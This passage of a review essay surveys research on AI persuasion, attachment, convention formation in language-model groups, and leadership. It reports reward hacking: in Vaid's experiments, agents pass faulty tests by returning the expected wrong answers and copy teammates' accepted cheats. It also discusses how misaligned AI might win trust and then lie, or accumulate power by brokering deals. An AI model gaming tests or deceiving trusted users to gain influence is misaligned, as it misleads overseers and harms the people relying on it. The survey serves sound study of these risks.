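| Friendly chat, then Yuu agrees | 0.63 |
| No Yuu | 0.36 |
| No chat, Yuu agrees | 0.20 |
| Friendly chat, Yuu never agrees | 0 |

Neither group in which Yuu agreed differed significantly from the group without Yuu, so the experiment provides better evidence that a doubter weakens persuasion than that a convert strengthens it. People became much more accepting once Yuu agreed, but part of this jump was a recovery, because they had been less accepting than the group without Yuu while Yuu was raising doubts.

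A friend who has found balanced meals easy to prepare provides useful evidence. But Yuu doesn't eat, and the researchers had programmed it to agree on the third turn however good or bad the arguments were. Its agreement was therefore not evidence about the diet or the arguments for it. Anyone who knew this would have good reason to ignore Yuu, so its agreement is a fairly clear case of a cue that bypasses people's judgement. At the station, hearing that the salesman has confirmed gives the student relevant information, because the salesman's decision determines whether the student gets a taxi.

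### Knowing that the source is an AI

Tomaino and a colleague found that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than people who thought they were talking to a person, and were more likely to come round to their partner's view. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

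In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade. Many thought it couldn't hold an opinion or its position was fixed in advance, so there was little point in arguing with it. Tomaino believes this made people more open to its arguments, because thinking of objections is one way to resist persuasion. The experiments randomly varied the label but apparently not how much people argued, so the evidence that the label matters is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The topics were also trivial, and people may argue harder with an AI about abortion or their own medical treatment.

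People seem to have misused the label's information about the source, because whether an AI can change its mind has no bearing on whether its argument for morning exercise is sound. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may therefore make them less critical of what it writes, even though disclosure is supposed to protect them.

Labeling an AI as human can make people feel closer to it. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI was better than people at creating a feeling of closeness, but only when it was labeled as human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was a person.

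These findings are compatible. People may see little point in confiding in something that can't care about them, or in arguing with something they can't convince. In both cases, the agent's influence depends on what the person believes about its mind, whether or not it understands the person. The findings also count against the strongest version of the "social actors" thesis, because people responded differently to similar text once they thought a machine had written it.

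*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes work by AISI in which 16,000 people played games that gave them a reason to keep information from an AI. The AI systems were still better than people at getting the players to reveal it.

### Warmth and attachment

Most of these experiments involve a single session, but people may use the same assistant every day for years. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of a month of use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

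The researchers varied the strength of the model's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning its humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. Unlike written instructions, this let them adjust the warmth in small, even steps. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on 100-point scales.

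| Outcome | Effect of a warmer model (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Makes the user feel understood | 10.3 |
| Leaves the user sad when conversations end | 6.0 |
| User relies on it | 2.7 |
| User intends to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |

Over time, the warmer models became less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, so the gap between them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. But participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, particularly in the last week, and faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About 23% of individual participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who talked with a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more person developed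 it.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, halfway to the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than this, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

The trial also bears on whether an agent has to understand people to influence them. Some models had access to the user's earlier conversations, and users clearly noticed, but the access had little effect on most outcomes. Warmth, however, made models seem about 13 points more personalised even when they had no memory of the user, so a warm manner alone can apparently make people feel understood.

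Warmth does not seem to have distorted people's judgement of how useful the models were, since they rated the warmer ones as no more helpful. Reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, rose by less than 3 points. The trial therefore gives only limited evidence that warmth makes people accept more of what a model tells them. Warmth mainly affected whether people wanted to keep talking. Some of it was also misleading, because a model that describes its own life experiences gives the user false information about what it is.

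Talking with a warmer model for a month did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But every participant talked with an AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off spending the time with friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) criticises two other long-term studies for also lacking a comparison group that didn't use AI. It also cites a six-week experiment in which people who used an AI companion became less lonely than people who received no help. The benefits may depend on how lonely users are to begin with and on what the companion encourages them to do.

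### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from psychology, people consider arguments carefully when they are motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. The theory describes how people respond to a finished message, so it suited older robots with fixed scripts. A language model composes its messages as it goes along, and researchers can influence them only indirectly.

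Vonschallen and colleagues therefore begin a step earlier, with the information available to the agent. Their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model distinguishes three kinds:

- Self-knowledge is information about the agent's own role and personality.
- User-knowledge is information about the person, such as their preferences.
- Context-knowledge is information about the topic and the surroundings.

The model predicts that changing any of these will change what the agent says and how it says it. This affects what the person thinks of the agent and the message, and therefore whether they are persuaded. The elaboration likelihood model doesn't predict this because it doesn't cover how the message was produced. An older theory by Friestad and Wright, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, includes what a persuader knows about the target and the topic. But it was designed for human persuaders, so it doesn't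 include instructions that tell the persuader who it is.

In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with an agent based on GPT-4. The researchers varied the information in its instructions and measured how far people changed their decisions to match its advice. Information about the user and the context made the agent more persuasive, but information about its own personality had no significant effect. The context information was about the topic, so the two kinds of information that helped closely match those in Friestad and Wright's theory. The role of the agent's personality, where the new model goes furthest beyond that theory, still lacks support, although the sample was small and the personality instructions may have been too weak.

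The benefit of knowing about the user also seems to conflict with the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive about politics. This may be because the tasks differ. Someone's fitness and past choices can determine which training plan is best for them, so an agent that knows about them can give better advice. The case for or against a government policy depends much less on the person hearing it.

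## How agents shape conventions and norms in groups

An agent that tailors its advice to a user is trying to change that user's decision. But conventions can form in a group without anyone planning them, through many small exchanges between people who only want to coordinate with whoever they meet.

### How a convention forms

Researchers use the naming game to study how groups form conventions. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a simple version in which each player keeps a list of words for one object, initially empty. In each round, two players are chosen at random as speaker and hearer. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both players delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it.

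Suppose four people who often share taxis need a name for the unmarked spot where the taxi stops.

| Round | Speaker | Hearer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse invents "gate" | Student | Student adds "gate" |
| 2 | Salesman invents "lamp" | Driver | Driver adds "lamp" |
| 3 | Student says "gate" | Salesman | Salesman now has both words |
| 4 | Salesman picks "gate" | Nurse | Match, so both keep only "gate" |
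| 5 | Nurse says "gate" | Driver | Driver now has both words |
| 6 | Driver picks "gate" | Student | Match, so all four have only "gate" |

Nobody proposed "gate" to the whole group. If the salesman had picked "lamp" in round 4, the group might have settled on that instead. In a large group, players invent about one word for every two players. These words spread for a while before the group quite suddenly agrees on one. The number of exchanges needed to reach agreement grows roughly with the group's size to the power of 1.5, so a group twice as large needs about 2.8 times as many.

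### How a minority can overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that a determined minority can change a convention even when everyone else uses the same word and anyone who tries another will fail to match their partner. They put 194 people into 10 online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, winning money if they matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know the group's size. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different one.

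In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

A few extra people can have such a large effect because each person they win over helps to win over others. Suppose players remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name was more common among them. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that a player has seen it more often than the old one is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each player who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. Centola and colleagues found that a model of this kind, with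 a memory of 9 to 13 encounters, correctly predicted 80% of players' choices.

The committed players kept using their name without ever arguing for it. But Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts it at around 10% in a simple naming game, and at 10% to 40% when people's commitment varies. The players also had no attachment to the old name beyond the money, whereas people may defend a religious custom or a dialect even when doing so harms them.

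### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game. In the main experiments, groups of 24 copies of one model chose from 10 letters. Each copy could see its last five encounters, and it gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions described a game with one other player and didn't mention a group, but all four models tested reached a group-wide convention, three of them by round 15. Groups of up to 200 also reached one.

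Some letters became the group's convention more often than others, even when the models had no initial preference. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third move, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and M then tended to become the convention. The bias came from how the model responded to failure. After a copy had played each letter once and failed to match both times, it switched to M 85% of the time if its last partner had played M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner had played Q.

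Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it did not appear when they tested agents alone with no history. But a single agent's responses to certain histories were already biased, so a tester could have found the bias by showing one agent the right sequence of moves. The group made those sequences common and let the small difference build up.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger groups by recording how each model responded to every possible history, then running the game from those records. Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preferences. For example, single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Chance decided many outcomes in small groups, but large enough groups always settled on the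 same word if they reached agreement.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied between models, from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Replacing a convention that the model favoured took more committed agents than replacing one it didn't. In Llama 3.1 groups, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, and Centola and colleagues' model predicts that shorter memories make conventions easier to overturn. Still, a threshold measured in people can't be assumed to hold for language models.

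Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. When they showed 14 models the instructions, most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply* (2025) that this advice would not produce agreement across a group, because pairs that each stuck to their first successful letter would settle on different letters. The advice also can't explain why a committed minority succeeds. These points are convincing, although the models may well have learned the habits from which the convention grew during training.

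An agent that can see the whole group's opinions may also follow the majority against its own leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents how many others held each of two opinions and asked them to choose. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

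P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

where *m* is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own bias. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, this falls to 8%, so the group stays with an opinion that its members would otherwise tend to reject.

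Such a group can also stay changed after the pressure ends. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, which reversed the group's position on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, and the new position persisted after the 35 left. But on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect. The paper attributes the danger to "small numbers" of hostile agents, but neither example used a small number.

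### When people and agents share a group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed people and AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, players were paired at random, and both partners described the same tangram, an abstract shape made of flat pieces, in one English sentence. Each player then saw the partner's sentence and a similarity score. People earned more money when the sentences were more similar. The people knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which ones. The agents ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and had instructions to maximise their own score.

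The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, where 1 would mean identical.

| Share of agents | Number of people | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, but more of them made agreement harder. Agreement recovered when agents made up 75% of the group, but by then the group was agreeing on the agents' way of describing the shape. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, people and agents converged on comparing the shape to real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". At 75%, the group listed geometric features, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". From 33.3% upwards, people moved further towards the agents' original way of describing the shape than the agents moved towards theirs.

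Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7% for their contribution to the final words. The score adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean equal influence per head. At 60.7%, each agent used the eventual winning words about one and a half times as often as each person did when those words first appeared. Agents therefore accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their share of the group but less than half. On a similar score for ideas, agents reached about 36%, so people had more influence per head over what the descriptions were about. When agents made up 75% of the group, their score for ideas was 100%.

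The researchers give two reasons for the agents' influence. Copies of one model start with a shared vocabulary, so the agents' first descriptions were much more alike than people's. The agents also changed their wording less from round to round. A person who met several agents would keep seeing similar sentences, and the best way to earn more was to write similar ones.

To test this, Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with 33.3% agents. They calculated the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words, so a ratio below 1 means the agents influenced the wording more than the ideas.

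| Agents | Final similarity | Ratio of ideas to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller, less consistent model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The results broadly fit the explanation. Less consistent agents let people agree among themselves, while stubborn agents made agreement harder but gained influence over ideas relative to their influence over words. That ratio could also rise because agents lost influence over words, so it doesn't show that stubbornness increased their influence overall.

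A bigger problem is that each condition had only one group, which is closer to one observation than to 24. If two talkative people in the 33.3% group had preferred incompatible descriptions, the result might have looked the same. The rise, fall and recovery therefore need to be replicated with many groups before anyone relies on the percentages. The study also used only one shape and one family of models. The participants came from universities in China and wrote in English, probably a second language for most of them, which may have made the agents' fluent phrases more attractive.

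### Cheating by example

A norm is about what people ought to do, while a convention may only be about what others do. People often learn what a group permits by watching it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up rule-breaking this way, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

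Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer the test expected. In team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

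Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who could see a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. But the agents who saw cheats may have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on, so in other experiments Vaid planted cheats in the records. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
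|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A teammate's example had a large effect on all three models, though for GPT-5.6-luna the effect was smaller than the difference between 4% and 94%. Much of that model's cheating was prompted by a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they couldn't see any teammate's work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable.

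An accepted cheat seems to influence agents both by acting as permission and by showing them how to pass. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, even though they saw the same code. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw, which suggests that a working method was useful to them even without approval.

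Agents were about as likely to copy the cheat whether or not the cheater recommended it in the team chat (53 of 84 with the message, 54 without). A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Warnings were less effective when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

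When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. So examples can have a lasting effect in some settings, but they didn't in the networks. All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, and an agent that could succeed honestly would have less reason to copy a cheat.

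### Influence without understanding

In these experiments, the most influential agents often had the least insight into others. Centola and colleagues' committed players followed a fixed rule. In many of Vaid's experiments, the influential teammate was a piece of code in a file, so it could not intend anything or understand anyone. Chen and colleagues' agents were trying to match one partner at a time, yet they changed the whole group's language.

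The agents that responded to these influences needed a little more ability. A player in the naming game has to remember what its partners did and adjust, but it doesn't have to consider what they believe. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they thought they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every model answered one opponent, even though they formed a convention across the population.

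The behavior of the language-model groups would not count as a convention under the philosopher David Lewis's influential definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis required members to expect each other to conform, and to know that everyone knows this. Tyler Burge objected that such accounts credit people with too much self-understanding. He gave the example of an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one, though the language is still conventional. Burge's example is about knowing the alternatives rather than knowing the group, but it supports the broader idea that people can follow a convention without understanding what makes it one. That idea fits the language-model groups well.

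Whether this kind of influence counts as social intelligence depends on the definition. A population that reaches a useful convention has some of the group-level ability that Dafoe and colleagues describe, even if no member understands how the group reached it. An agent that always repeats one word doesn't meet the *PERSO* definition, because it infers nothing about other minds. It could still meet Li and colleagues' definition if its goal was to spread that word.

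That seems too generous, because the same agent would keep repeating its word in a group where it had no chance of success. A better sign of social intelligence would be changing its approach when leading by example isn't working. Researchers could test for this by putting an agent in one naming game as part of a 15% minority and in another as part of a 30% minority, and letting it send messages as well as choose words. An agent that recruited allies in the first game but only kept repeating its word in the second would be responding to the group it was in.

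## What it takes to lead without the power to compel

An agent that recruits allies in a naming game is starting to lead, because its success depends on others choosing to follow it. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, the economist Benjamin Hermalin (1998) argues that leadership differs from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily. A leader who can't give orders or punish anyone has to give people another reason to follow.

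### Bases of power

The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of social power, and Raven later added a sixth. In *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’*, Gladden (2014) considers how a robot might use each.

| Base of power | How a robot might use it | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Threatening people | Yes |
| Reward | Handing out rewards | No, unless it withholds something it owes them |
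| Legitimate | Filling an official role | Not in itself, but penalties often back up an office |
| Expert | Seeming to have special skills | No |
| Informational | Controlling what people find out | No, but it can be manipulative |
| Referent | Being liked, admired or identified with | No |

The travel assistant at the station has no vouchers, penalties or office, so it has only the last three.

Anthropologists make a similar distinction between two kinds of high status. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) defines dominance as status that rests on force or the threat of it, and prestige as deference that people give freely. The blog essay *Social Status* points out that people tend to avoid those who dominate them but seek out those they admire.

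*The evolution of prestige* explains this deference as something people give in return for the chance to learn. Natural selection favoured people who could identify the most successful members of their group and copy them. Copying a skilled hunter well requires spending time with the hunter, so people also evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to those they wanted to learn from.

A chatbot may offer much worth learning, but it helps anyone who asks, whether or not they defer to it. On this theory, people could take its advice about tax without giving it any wider standing. But the tendency to defer evolved long before chatbots, so a display of skill might still trigger it even when deference brings no benefit.

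### Gladden's charismatic robots

Gladden finds referent power the hardest of the six to imagine in a robot, but expects robots to have it. The argument is about what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, in which people obey out of devotion to a leader's exceptional character. A robot might inspire such devotion through superior morality, knowledge so vast that people find it intoxicating, or romantic allure.

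Gladden also argues that people will accept these leaders without ever deciding to. They will defer to robots in many small ways and realize only later that they are obeying them. Email became part of life in the same way, and few managers could remember deciding to answer it at night. In 1983, only 23% of American computer owners thought they would find email very useful. Three decades later, it took up to a quarter of a typical manager's working day.

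Much of the evidence for the three kinds of charisma comes from fiction, such as the robot Maria in *Metropolis*, who incites workers to revolt. Such stories show that people can imagine following a robot, but not that they would. The email example is better evidence that people drift into depending on technology, but depending on a tool is different from devotion to a leader. Gladden accepts a similar distinction in saying that passengers who step back when a recorded voice tells them to are really obeying the people who run the railway.

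The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that affection leads to obedience. Warmth made models seem much more like friends but only slightly increased people's reliance on them. But a month may be too short for the gradual process Gladden describes.

If people follow a robot without noticing, it is unclear whether they follow voluntarily. One test is whether they would keep following the robot once someone told them they were doing so.

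### Leading by giving advice

Game theory can describe a leader who only recommends what each person should do. Suppose two taxi firms serve a station, and each has to decide whether to stay small or expand. Firm A's payoff is listed first.

| | Firm B stays small | Firm B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays small** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm A expands** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, since each firm wants to expand only if the other doesn't. If they can't agree on which should give way, the stable outcome is for each to stay small with probability two thirds. Either choice then earns a firm 14/3, or about 4.67, on average. One time in nine, both expand and earn nothing.

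Now suppose an adviser picks one of three outcomes at random, with equal probability: both stay small, only A expands, or only B expands. It tells each firm only what that firm should do. Both firms know the rule.

- A firm told to expand knows that the other was told to stay small. Following the advice earns 7, while ignoring it earns 6.
- A firm told to stay small knows there is an even chance that the other was told to expand. Following the advice earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while ignoring it earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

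Each firm therefore does best by following the advice if it expects the other to do so. Each firm's average payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. Such a rule is called a correlated equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An adviser can do slightly better by telling both firms to stay small half the time and choosing each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. Each firm then earns 5.25 on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) confirms that their total of 10.5 is the most any correlated equilibrium of this game can achieve.

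The adviser has to give its advice privately. If a firm learned that both had been told to stay small, it would expand and earn 7 instead of 6. But this secrecy isn't manipulative, because the firms know how the adviser chooses and would agree to the rule in advance.

An adviser that keeps its rule vague can sometimes achieve more. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) describes a similar game in which both firms earn 5 if they stay small. The adviser always tells both to stay small. The firms don't know this and assume the three outcomes are equally likely, so they obey and earn more than any correlated equilibrium would give them. In another example, two divisions of a company need to choose the same technical standard, but the recommendations they receive never match. The divisions follow the recommendations anyway because they don't realise they are linked.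 Vagueness can therefore help or harm followers, and in both examples the influence would fail if the followers learned the rule.

This kind of leader needs to know the payoffs but very little about what anyone is thinking. It could even be a simple machine that draws lots. But the followers need to trust the leader to stick to its rule, and to trust each other.

### Whether people follow the advice

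Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested this in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, with people playing Chicken for slightly different payoffs. They announced how they would choose the recommendations, then gave each player one in private. Theory predicts that players without advice will earn 5.4 on average.

| Type of advice | Average earnings if both follow it | Is following best if the other player follows? | Did people tend to follow it? |
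|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | Yes | More often |
| Taking turns at random | 6.00 | Yes | More often |
| Bad | 4.80 | Yes | Less often |
| Very good | 6.80 | Not when told to give way | Less often |

People usually followed advice only when doing so was in their own interest and also improved on what they could expect without the advice. The "bad" advice was just as stable in theory, but people were less willing to follow it. The "very good" advice would have made both players better off, but a player told to give way could earn more by refusing.

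*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, an experiment by Cason and Sharma, suggests that followers' doubts about each other are a large part of the problem. People were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing against other people, but they played the recommended equilibrium against robots that always obeyed. They still did so when other people received the robots' earnings, so a dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't explain the reluctance. Likewise, the student at the station may trust the assistant completely and still take the bus because they doubt that others will follow its advice.

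### Leading by example

In Hermalin's model, the leader has information that the followers lack, and a reason to mislead them. In a simple version, a leader and a follower work on a project that earns θ times their total effort, and each gets half. An effort of *e* costs the person who makes it *e*²/2. The project is either poor (θ = 1) or good (θ = 2), and only the leader knows which.

If both people knew the project's quality, each would choose an effort of θ/2, which is 0.5 on a poor project and 1 on a good one. On a good project, the total surplus would be 2 × (1 + 1) − ½ − ½ = 3. Efforts of 2 each would raise it to 4, but neither person would work that hard, because half of what each produces goes to the other.

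When only the leader knows whether the project is good, announcing that it is good achieves nothing. If the follower believed the announcement, a leader with a poor project would make it too, because the follower would work 0.5 harder and the leader's half of the result would be worth 0.25. Like other cheap talk between people whose interests differ, the claim isn't credible.

The leader can instead start work first, where the follower can see. To be convincing, the leader has to work harder than a leader with a poor project would ever find worthwhile. An honest leader with a poor project ends up with 0.375. One who works *e* to fool the follower gets

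½(*e* + 1) − *e*²/2

This is equal to 0.375 when *e* = (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. A leader with a good project therefore works 1.21 instead of 1. The follower sees this, concludes that the project is good, and works 1. The total surplus is

2 × (1.21 + 1) − 0.73 − 0.50 = 3.19

The pair do better than the 3.00 they would get if both knew the truth, because the need to prove it makes the leader work harder. The follower gets all of the improvement, and the leader gets slightly less than if both knew (1.48 instead of 1.50).

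Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, extends the model to larger groups. With three workers, it is best for the second to see only the leader's effort and the third to see only the second's, so that the second worker has to set an example too. Total surplus is about 14% higher than when both followers watch the leader. Zhou suggests that a charity could likewise ask donors one after another, without showing later donors the full list of earlier gifts.

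Real followers may respond to a leader's example more out of reciprocity than because of what it reveals. *Leadership in Teams*, an experiment on Hermalin's model, found this pattern, with people apparently working hard because the leader had. A leader's words may also matter more than the model allows, and Weber, in *The Economics of Leadership*, treats them as a source of influence alongside example.

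### A leader whose effort costs little

In Hermalin's model, a software agent's hard work can convince a follower that a project is good, even though the agent can work all night at little cost. Suppose effort costs the agent a tenth of what it costs a person, and the agent would choose an effort of 10 on a good project and 5 on a poor one. To pass off a poor project as good, it would have to put in 5 extra units of effort, which would cost 1.25 more than they earned. The follower's extra work would earn the agent only 0.25, so pretending would leave it worse off. Whenever effort costs the leader at most half of what it costs the follower, the leader can convince the follower without working harder than it otherwise would.

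Followers can judge a project by how hard the agent works on it because the agent can keep increasing its effort when a project deserves it. If extra effort has no downside for the agent up to some limit, such as the number of hours in a day, the agent will work to that limit on every project, and its followers will learn nothing from watching. They will also learn nothing if the agent has no stake in the result, or if its developer told it to work hard whatever the project.

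An artificial agent can lead by example if it would work less on a worse project. One way to arrange this is to give it a fixed budget of computing time, reward it for results and let people see which projects it chooses. Hermalin also proposed leading by sacrifice, where the leader gives up some of their payoff. If the agent's money belongs to its developer, a sacrifice may reveal more about the developer's confidence than the agent's.

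Reciprocity is harder for an artificial agent to establish. A volunteer who sees a colleague stay until midnight may feel obliged to stay too, but might not feel that obligation to a program that never gets tired.

### From persuasion to power

Neither the adviser nor the leader by example needs to be eloquent. A common worry about AI, however, is that persuasive skill alone would be enough to give it leadership or power. The argument depends on five premises:

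1. AI systems are better at persuasion than people.
2. They can get the attention of the people whose choices matter.
3. Those people will trust them.
4. Those people will act as the AI system wants, and keep doing so.
5. Rivals and institutions won't prevent this influence from becoming power.

There is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than people in written conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it beat champion debaters, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages slowly, so it may have less of an advantage in a meeting. These experiments also measured opinions on single issues, whereas a leader has to keep a group together through decisions that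 some members dislike.

Getting people's attention is a much bigger obstacle. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Simon cites an estimate from this study that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning. The estimate favours chatbots by assuming that they are as effective in the real world as in the experiment, while advertisements keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts the researchers consulted. Using the median figure of 14% would cut the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement from $100 to about $7, well below the estimate for chatbots. The problem of attention is much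 smaller for a popular assistant that people already consult every day.

Daily use could also build trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems with harmful goals, argues that such a system would be more like an adviser who is nearly always right than the salesman people picture. People who ignored its advice would often regret it, and those who checked everything would fall behind those who didn't. If the system then lied, the lie would look just like its earlier useful advice.

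This argument is serious because a good record offers little protection against a rare lie. An adviser that tells 99 useful truths and one lie is still 99% accurate, even if the lie is the only claim that mattered to it. But the adviser has to choose lies that people can't easily check, and it risks its reputation each time. The essay accepts that other AI systems might help by exposing it, but doubts that they would always be willing or able to.

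Even a trusted adviser's influence may not last. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded within months, so a leader who relied on arguments alone might have to persuade people of the same things repeatedly.

### Binder's case for mutual gains

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI system could gain power without deceiving anyone or being liked. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that would benefit them and show them the evidence. If the action also benefits the persuader, both sides gain.

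A persuader who knows what many people want can find deals that they would miss. Suppose Ann wants Bob's seat on a committee, Bob wants Carol's and Carol wants Ann's. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, but someone who has talked to all three can arrange one that suits everyone. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs and 323,400 possible three-way swaps of this kind, so a system that could search them all would have a great advantage.

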